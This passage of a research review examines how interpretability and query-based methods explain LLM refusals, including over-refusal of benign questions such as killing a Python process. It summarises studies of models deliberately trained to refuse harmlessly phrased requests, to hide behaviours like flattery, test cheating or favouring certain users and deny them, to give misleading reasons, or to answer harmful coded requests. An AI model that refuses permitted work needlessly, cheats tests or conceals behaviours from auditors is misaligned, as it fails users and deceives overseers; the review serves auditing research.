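Models also decline requests that are incomplete, impossible or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the values were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

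Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on whether Gemma refused. On a test set where it had originally refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones, it now refused at least 92 percent of each. The directions differed mainly in how Gemma worded its replies. With one, it said it was an AI without personal experiences, while with others it raised moral objections or asked for more context.

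Part of the agreement is a ceiling effect, since nearly every prompt ended in refusal. At moderate strengths, the directions from safety refusals raised refusal rates faster than those from requests the model couldn't fulfil. The rest of the agreement is to be expected if the directions overlap. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 could each combine a shared part with a separate part of equal length, and the shared part would be enough to cause refusals.

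When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma refused between 0 and 15 percent of the safety prompts it had always refused before. It still refused 34 to 45 percent of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported, or that treated it as a person, so a single safety direction does not account for these refusals.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. It uses 213 sets of four prompts, and the prompts in each set share a topic and format. One prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, so the model should admit it doesn't know. Another asks about a real but sensitive target, so the model should refuse on safety grounds. The other two are controls, one for each of these prompts, that differ from them as little as possible but that the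 model should answer.

Subtracting each control from its partner gives a knowledge direction and a safety direction. At the layer where the two were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line halfway between them, but this isn't additional evidence because it follows geometrically from the cosine similarity. Even two perpendicular directions would have projections of 0.71.

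The team also checked whether the shared prompt templates could explain the resemblance. They argue that if templates alone were responsible, the controls should be at least as similar to each other as the refused prompts are. The controls were more similar (0.94 against 0.90 in Llama 3). This fits the template explanation, but the team treats it as ruling that explanation out. The subtraction is the better safeguard because it removes whatever the template adds equally to a prompt and its control.

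The overlap was uneven. A classifier trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls was right about 80 to 86 percent of the time on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58 to 63 percent of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. The difference in grounds was clearest in the final layers, where the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The difference in the final layers fits this account, but the uneven transfer already appeared in early layers, so some information about the type of refusal is probably present from the start.

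### Does the model represent the request as harmful?

A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts could represent harmfulness, refusal or both, because models refuse nearly all of the harmful prompts and answer nearly all of the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), separated harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful instructions that the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these prompts grouped mostly by harmfulness, so a harmless instruction that the model refused lay closer to other harmless instructions than to harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they grouped by whether the model refused.

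Activations can provide evidence about the cause of a needless refusal that a black-box tester doesn't have. If a model refuses the Python question and its activation at the end of the question resembles its activations for harmless requests, then it probably did not refuse because it represented the request as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the distinction by intervening on the model. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which they interpret to mean that the model's judgment of harm had not changed.

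The answer may also have stayed "No" because the refusal direction favours negative words, which would push the model towards "No" whatever its judgment was. A reader of the team's post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, raised a related objection, asking whether answering "No" counts as a refusal at all. The team replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's function, and that the direction may work by directly eliciting refusal words. The change to "Certainly" is therefore better evidence for a harmfulness direction than the unchanged "No" is for a separate judgment.

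Later work supports some separation between the two directions. In *HARC* (2026), their similarity varies by layer, and in Llama 3.1 8B they differ most in the late layers. In *Minionese* (2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra studied why models refuse less reliably in some languages. In many cases a classifier could still detect harmfulness in the activations, but the activations did not extend far enough along the refusal direction. They found no case in which harmfulness registered fully and only the refusal step failed. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that an intact refusal mechanism can receive too weak a signal.

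### When the context changes and the question stays the same

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct application to context. It presents questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge both as open questions and as multiple choice. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions that Llama usually refused when they were open. The persona study described earlier had found that asking for a bare label lowers refusals in some models and raises them in others.

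For those questions, the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and a refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format and about 0.04 in multiple choice, compared with about 0.03 for benign questions. The format therefore seems to affect the computation that leads to refusal, not just the form of the final answer. In Qwen3, the difference was small and based on few refused questions.

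Cosine similarity can fall even if the projection stays the same, because it divides the projection by the length of the activation, which can grow when a format adds something unrelated. The two prompts also differed in more than one way, since only the multiple-choice version listed answers and had a system prompt about an exam.

Epifantsev and colleagues kept the question and the options fixed and varied the instructions to isolate the cause. When the instructions described the task as multiple choice, the probability that Llama's reply would begin like a refusal was about 50 percent. Adding an instruction to answer with only a letter cut that to about 5 percent, whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message. Three different wordings had similar effects.

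They also disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that contributed most to choosing a letter. Doing so raised the probability of a refusal-like opening from less than 1 percent to about 5 percent, while disabling random heads changed it little. This is causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But the probability stayed far below 50 percent, so these heads explain only a small part of the format's effect. The same test had little effect on refusals in Qwen3.

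### A direction inherits the flaws of its prompts

A difference in means contains every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are longer or contain more commands, the direction will reflect length or commands as well as harm. Confounded prompt pairs have the same problem on a smaller scale.

Suppose that in the two-number example the first number tracks harm and the second tracks whether the request is a command. A harmful question with activation (4, 1) and a harmless command with activation (0, 4) then both score 3.2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives more weight to the phrasing than to the harm.

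Intervening on the activation doesn't remove this problem. If only the first number affects refusal, adding (3, 4) to the activation still causes refusals, because it adds 3 to the first number. The experiment shows that at least part of the direction affects refusals, but not that all of it does. The score can therefore predict refusals poorly on new prompts, even when the direction has a strong causal effect.

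In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this kind of failure in probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Their probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with more than 98 percent accuracy when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. On other collections of harmful prompts, the probes classified less than half of the prompts as harmful, and in some cases almost none.

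To find out what the probes had learned, the team replaced the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones and kept the structure, turning a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 79 percent of the edited prompts from one collection as harmful, but only 4 percent after the team reworded them, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's safe questions, which include the one about killing a Python process.

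Two further results suggest that a probe may need to learn very little. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84 to 100 percent accuracy on the original collections. Probes that read activations from the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94 to 98 percent. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the models themselves whether each prompt was harmful, they classified at least 96 percent correctly. The models could therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes relied on an easier difference between the two sets.

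These results matter for refusal directions. Arditi and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, the general instruction collection, and many of their harmful ones from AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues used all three datasets. A direction computed by contrasting these prompts probably reflects some of the same phrasing. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction also comes from contrasting harmful and harmless instructions, so it needs the same kind of check.

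Matched prompts, such as the sets of four that Son and colleagues wrote, are a partial remedy. Joad and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite the prompts behind a direction to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the direction. When safety prompts were rewritten as requests beyond a model's abilities, the number of replies that cited such limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Topic alone can't explain that change. But two of the six rewritings had no such effect, and the language model may have changed other features of the wording too.

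### Many explanations can pass the same tests

Even if researchers avoided all these confounds and could examine every number in a network, they might find several incompatible accounts of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network small enough to search exhaustively.

The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The earlier example of a system that refuses whenever a user's job doesn't match the topic follows this rule. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and output 1 if either is true.

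Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies for explaining a network. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Using it, they found that many different circuits computed XOR perfectly and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. To test the match, researchers replace the value of one step in the algorithm with the value it would have had for a different input, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, and each matched several sets of neurons.

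This differs from the observational equivalence that limits a black-box tester, because a researcher with full access knows the network's weights and activations and is unsure only which simpler description should count as its algorithm. Stricter criteria might reduce that uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do or lets people control it. That may be enough for a developer, but not for an auditor who has to state the actual reason for a refusal. The experiment used tiny networks, so it doesn't show how many rival explanations exist for refusals in a large model.

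Méloux, Portet and others developed the point in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in for the network whose parameters researchers have to estimate. These estimates need a margin of error and a comparison with alternatives, including what the same method finds in a network with random weights.

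A refusal direction is an estimate that can vary a lot with the prompts used to compute it. Joad and colleagues drew prompts at random from their 11 categories five times and computed a direction from each draw in the same way. Removing each direction from a Qwen model eliminated between 17 and 64 percent of its refusals on the same test set. A researcher who had computed only one direction might have concluded that it was central to refusal or fairly minor.

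### What a direction leaves out

A refusal direction doesn't show which features of a prompt moved the model along it. Suppose the Python question scores 1 in an empty conversation and 5 after the complaint about the colleague. To find out what raised the score, the researcher has to vary the prompt as a black-box tester would, with the same placebos and controls.

The choice of layer and token position also limits what a direction can show. Joad and colleagues took most of their measurements just before the reply begins, when the refusal may already be determined. They note that information about the input could appear earlier, as it did at the end of the instruction in Zhao and colleagues' study.

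A refusal direction also doesn't describe guardrails outside the model. These studies used open-weight models that researchers ran without a separate filter. If a commercial provider's filter blocks a request before the model reads it, the model computes no activations for that request. If the guardrail is a probe that reads the model's activations, it still has its own weights and threshold, which can't be determined from the model's refusal direction. Even if Anthropic found a clear refusal direction in Claude Opus 4.7, that might not explain the biology refusals that its filter appears to have produced.

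## Does access to the model's internals recover the rule better than queries do?

Reading a model's activations doesn't guarantee better predictions of its refusals than querying it does. To compare the two approaches, researchers need models whose true rules they know. Nobody outside the developers, and perhaps nobody at all, knows the full refusal rule of a commercial system. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted known rules in 720 small models and checked how well different methods recovered them.

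### Planting a rule and trying to recover it

Each model makes a yes/no decision about an input with ten labelled fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. In one scenario the model decides whether to buy a car, using fields such as brand, price and condition, and in another it picks films. In the third, which is the closest to refusals, it judges whether a request violates a policy, using fields such as the user's authorization and the estimated risk.

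The rules are decision trees that use one to four of the ten fields. A three-field rule might check whether oversight is low, then whether logging is off, then whether the estimated risk is above 70. The team trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only the models that followed the rule more than 95 percent of the time.

The models also learned to explain themselves in different ways:

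- A third of them gave a faithful reason after each decision, naming the fields that mattered.
- A third learned only the decisions, with no explanations.
- A third gave correct decisions but misleading reasons, taken from another rule that used none of the same fields.

An investigator received ten random inputs and the model's decision on each. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 more inputs. The score is the share of those predictions that were correct, and guessing would get about half right. Some versions of the investigator also received the output of one internal tool on the same ten inputs. Another version received the model's own explanation, which the team obtained by making the model continue "yes, because" or "no, because".

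| Evidence | No explanations | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus the best internal method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions, assuming a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

For models without explanations, the best internal method raised accuracy by 4.7 points. It helped more with finding the right fields, raising the F1 score from 61.6 to 78.4 percent. F1 combines the share of the rule's fields that the investigator named with the share of named fields that were correct. Asking the model was the best approach when its explanations were faithful, but when they misled, asking was worse than not asking.

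The last row comes from a simple program that generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten decisions and combined their votes. It read no activations, yet it achieved between 45 and 95 percent of the internal method's gain, depending on the condition. A correct assumption about the form of the rule can therefore replace much of what the internals provide, although someone testing a real guardrail would rarely know that form.

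### Why gradients helped and other readings did not

The best internal method, relevance patching, refines the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if part of the input changed slightly. An ordinary gradient scored 77.9 percent on the models without explanations. The other internal methods scored between 73.3 and 74.9 percent, no better than the ten decisions alone. They included the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model into predictions of the next word, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that researchers can label.

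Zhong and colleagues examined why each method's scores varied in the car scenario. After they accounted for a field's identity and value, whether the field belonged to the rule explained another 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching's scores. It explained only another 2 percent for the logit lens, where the field's identity explained 47 percent.

One model's rule was to buy any used car. The sparse autoencoder found features for BMWs, particular car models and the condition of goods. Such features are active whenever a text mentions these things, whether or not the decision depends on them, so the investigator couldn't tell which one mattered.

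The methods tested did not include refusal directions. Like the logit lens, a refusal score measures how strongly the model leans towards an outcome, but the tester usually learns the outcome from the reply anyway. Scores for ten unrelated prompts would probably reveal little about which features caused the refusals. They should be more informative when the prompts differ in only one respect.

### Would better queries have closed the gap?

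The investigators had to work with random inputs, which almost never form a minimal pair because their numeric fields nearly always differ. Random inputs also cover complicated rules badly. Every method scored between about 57 and 61 percent on four-field rules, partly because there were too few examples. Such a rule has 16 branches, and ten random inputs reach fewer than eight of them on average. Even an investigator who knew every check in the tree, but had to learn each branch's outcome from the ten decisions, would correctly predict only about 74 percent of the remaining cases.

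If the investigator could choose the inputs instead, they could start with one whose numeric fields are all at the bottom of their range. They could then change one field at a time, moving numeric fields to the top of their range and switching the others to their other value. This takes eleven queries. In a four-field rule, changing a relevant field leads to a different branch, which has the opposite outcome slightly more than half the time, so the investigator would find about two of the four fields, with few false alarms. With ten random inputs, relevance patching found 46 percent of the fields in these rules, and 19 percent of the fields it named were wrong. Without access to the internals, the investigator found 28 percent, and half of the fields they named were wrong.

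This calculation suggests that careful queries could match the internal method at finding fields, though nobody has run the experiment. The eleven inputs would be very similar, so they might be worse for predicting decisions on other inputs. An investigator who chose the inputs could still read gradients on each of them.

A gradient and a set of minimal pairs both estimate what would happen if one field changed, but the gradient does so for all ten fields at once. Similarly, Casper and colleagues note that some searches for a system's weaknesses use many queries to estimate gradients that internal access would provide directly. In *Pando*, too, the advantage of relevance patching was largest when queries were scarce, at about 10 points with three queries, and shrank as the number grew.

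The experiment therefore mostly measures how quickly an investigator can learn a rule that enough queries would reveal anyway. It provides less evidence about questions that no number of queries can settle, such as which of two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs is responsible for a refusal.

Real refusal rules are also harder to study than these. The tester has no list of ten fields, and the trigger may be something vague, like an angry tone. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in the simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. That is reasonable, but a rule that brief extra training adds to a small model may leave different traces from refusal behavior that a large model acquired over months.

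### Asking the model

The team calls one source of error in such comparisons the elicitation confounder. Suppose an auditor uses an internal tool and discovers that a model refuses lawyers more often than other users. If asking the model would have revealed this, the discovery doesn't show that the auditor needed the tool. A fair comparison gives investigators with and without the tool the same queries and the same chance to question the model.

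Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help an ideal investigator who already has the model's past decisions, its explanation and a new input. The tool can improve the investigator's accuracy only if its output contains further information about the model's decision on the new input, and the maximum gain grows with the square root of the amount of that information.

Otherwise, the limit is loose, since less than a hundredth of a bit would permit a gain of 5 percentage points. It also applies only to ideal investigators. A real investigator may benefit from a tool because it points out a pattern already visible in the ten decisions.

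Testers can ask a model why it refused, but Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that such justifications tend to be unfaithful. Newer results are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanations help another model predict what the first one will do. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations are therefore useful evidence, although about two thirds of those errors remained.

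A model's stated rules for refusing can differ widely from its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama model that said it would not respond to requests invoking discrimination, then complied when a user asked for an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for stating rules that matched its behaviour. An outside model that relied on the stated rules then improved its refusal predictions from 36 to 92 percent. These rules describe whole categories of request, so they cover content much better than context.

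In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained a Qwen model to say whether it would still refuse, or still answer, without a system prompt describing the user's role. The training answers came from the model's earlier behaviour, which shifted somewhat during training. Where the old and new behaviour implied different answers, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 63 percent of the time. This suggests that the model was not just repeating its training data, but its explanation was out of date in more than a third of these cases.

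Both methods require training the model, and outsiders usually can't train a commercial one. They can still ask the model why it refused and treat the answer as a hypothesis. If the answer attributes the refusal of the Python question to the complaint, the tester can remove the complaint and see whether the refusal disappears. Asking takes one query and may suggest a trigger that the tester had not considered. If a separate filter blocked the request, however, the model may have no information about the reason.

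### Searching for behaviours nobody has listed

*Pando* tells the investigator which ten fields might matter. In *AuditBench*, by contrast, the investigator doesn't know what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

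With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. With the three best tools, none of which read activations, it succeeded between 51.6 and 58.0 percent of the time. These tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, then made the target begin its reply with chosen words, write the user's next message or continue a text outside the chat format. A tester with only a chat window can't do these things, so "black-box access" covers a wide range of abilities.

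Internal tools gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Steering models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3 percent. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

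One of the 14 behaviours depends on context in the same way as refusing lawyers does. The model gives only positive feedback to users who are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through chat, and no tool for inspecting the model's internals helped. When the agent used a tool that made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. This suggested the hypothesis, which the agent tested by comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

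Useful evidence was often not enough for the agent to succeed. In a model that cheats on programming tests, sparse autoencoders picked up features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, *AuditBench* measures both what a tool reveals and how well a particular agent uses it. Zhong and colleagues add that the benchmark neither limits the number of queries nor controls the models' statements about themselves, so it can't isolate the contribution of the internals.

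A newer method uses access to the weights to get models to describe what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to do this, using hundreds of models with known behaviours. With the add-on, the agent succeeded in 59 percent of *AuditBench* investigations. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53 percent for the next best tool, but the best result in *AuditBench* itself is 58.0 percent, so the lead may be only one point.

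They also tried the add-on on nine models that had been secretly trained to answer harmful requests written in code. Its output revealed the loss of refusals at least once for seven of the nine, but never mentioned the code. Someone studying a refusal rule could therefore learn from it that a model's refusals had changed, but not in which context.

### How much access should auditors have?

These experiments don't settle what auditors need, partly because auditors want to know more than which inputs a system refuses. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to show that a model doesn't adapt its views to a user's politics. Queries can only provide examples, so it would be stronger evidence to show that the model's activations contain no trace of the user's politics. The same reasoning applies to whether a user's profession affects refusals. But the activations probably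 do contain the profession, since a suitable reply depends on it, and the auditor would still have to find out whether it affects refusals.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the tasks that most need internal analysis, including finding intentions that don't show in a model's outputs, confirming that a model lacks some ability, and giving guarantees that go beyond the tested inputs. Queries can't do the last two without strong assumptions.

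It is unclear whether current internal methods can recover the rule behind a refusal. Barez and colleagues explain that many of these methods study a simplified stand-in for the model, and that a mechanism missing from the stand-in may still exist in the original. They describe internal and behavioural methods as complementary, and leave open whether developers would need internal understanding if they could ensure safety in other ways.

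There are good reasons to start with queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they are easy to repeat, work for any type of system, and carry less risk than deeper access. Their results also reflect how the system behaves in practice, although a model that recognizes a test can weaken that advantage. The advantage matters a great deal for refusals because a query's result, unlike a reading of activations, includes the effect of every filter a user would face.

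Internal analysis also requires a lot of computing. According to Barez and colleagues, training one kind of stand-in for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and commercial models are often much larger.

Auditors could examine internals without taking a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers run the auditors' analyses on their own servers, or let auditors work in a secure room on site. They also recommend giving auditors documents, training data and details of how the system works in use. For refusals, this additional information may be the most useful kind of access, because a diagram of the guardrails and a log of which one acted would show whether a filter or the model refused. Auditors may be unable to determine this from queries, and a refusal direction would show it only indirectly.

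### A hypothetical combined design

A researcher with internal access could read the model's activations during an ordinary factorial experiment. Son and colleagues took internal readings on sets of four matched prompts, but they varied the request and left the effects of earlier conversation for future work. The design below is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented.

The researcher would write many sets of four prompts like the Python example, using "kill" or "stop", with or without the complaint. Each set would also need a placebo, such as the message about holiday plans. For every prompt, the researcher would record the refusal rate, a harmfulness score at the end of the question and a refusal score just before the reply. The directions used to compute the two scores would have to come from other, matched prompts, because a direction that partly reflects anger would make the complaint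 look harmful whether or not the model represents it as harmful.

Suppose the refusal rates are again 2, 10, 20 and 60 percent. The refusal scores could help explain the 32-point interaction.

| Prompt | Refusal rate | Refusal score if evidence adds up | Refusal score if the combination matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop", no complaint | 2% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "stop", after the complaint | 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
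| "kill", no complaint | 20% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| "kill", after the complaint | 60% | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the third column, the complaint adds 1.5 and "kill" adds 2.0, whether or not the other is present. The interaction would then appear only when the model turns its score into a decision. In the last column, the two together add much more than the sum of their separate effects, so the model must have combined them before that point. Refusal rates alone can hardly distinguish these cases. The score is available for every prompt, including those the model answers. But the researcher would first have to use other prompts to check that equal steps in the score correspond to equal steps in the log-odds of refusal.

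If the complaint raises refusals of the "kill" question and the placebo does not, the harmfulness score could help locate the source of that effect.

| | Refusal score rises | Refusal score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score rises | The complaint probably makes the model represent the question as more harmful. | A separate guardrail may be reacting to the same signs of harm. |
| Harmfulness score stays the same | The model may have learned to refuse after angry messages, whatever the question. | A filter outside the model, or a process that neither direction captures, is probably responsible. |

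A developer would respond differently to each result. If the harmfulness score rises, the developer should add training examples of harmless questions from angry users, so that the model learns to judge them correctly. If only the refusal score rises, the model already represents the question correctly, and the developer should look for training examples that link anger with refusal. If neither score rises, the developer could run the same model without its filters to see whether a filter caused the refusal.

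This evidence is still correlational. To test the explanation, the researcher could take the "kill" question without the complaint and raise its refusal score by the amount the complaint had added. If refusals then rise from 20 to about 60 percent, the higher score is enough to produce the complaint's effect. If they stay near 20 percent, the complaint must work mainly in some other way.
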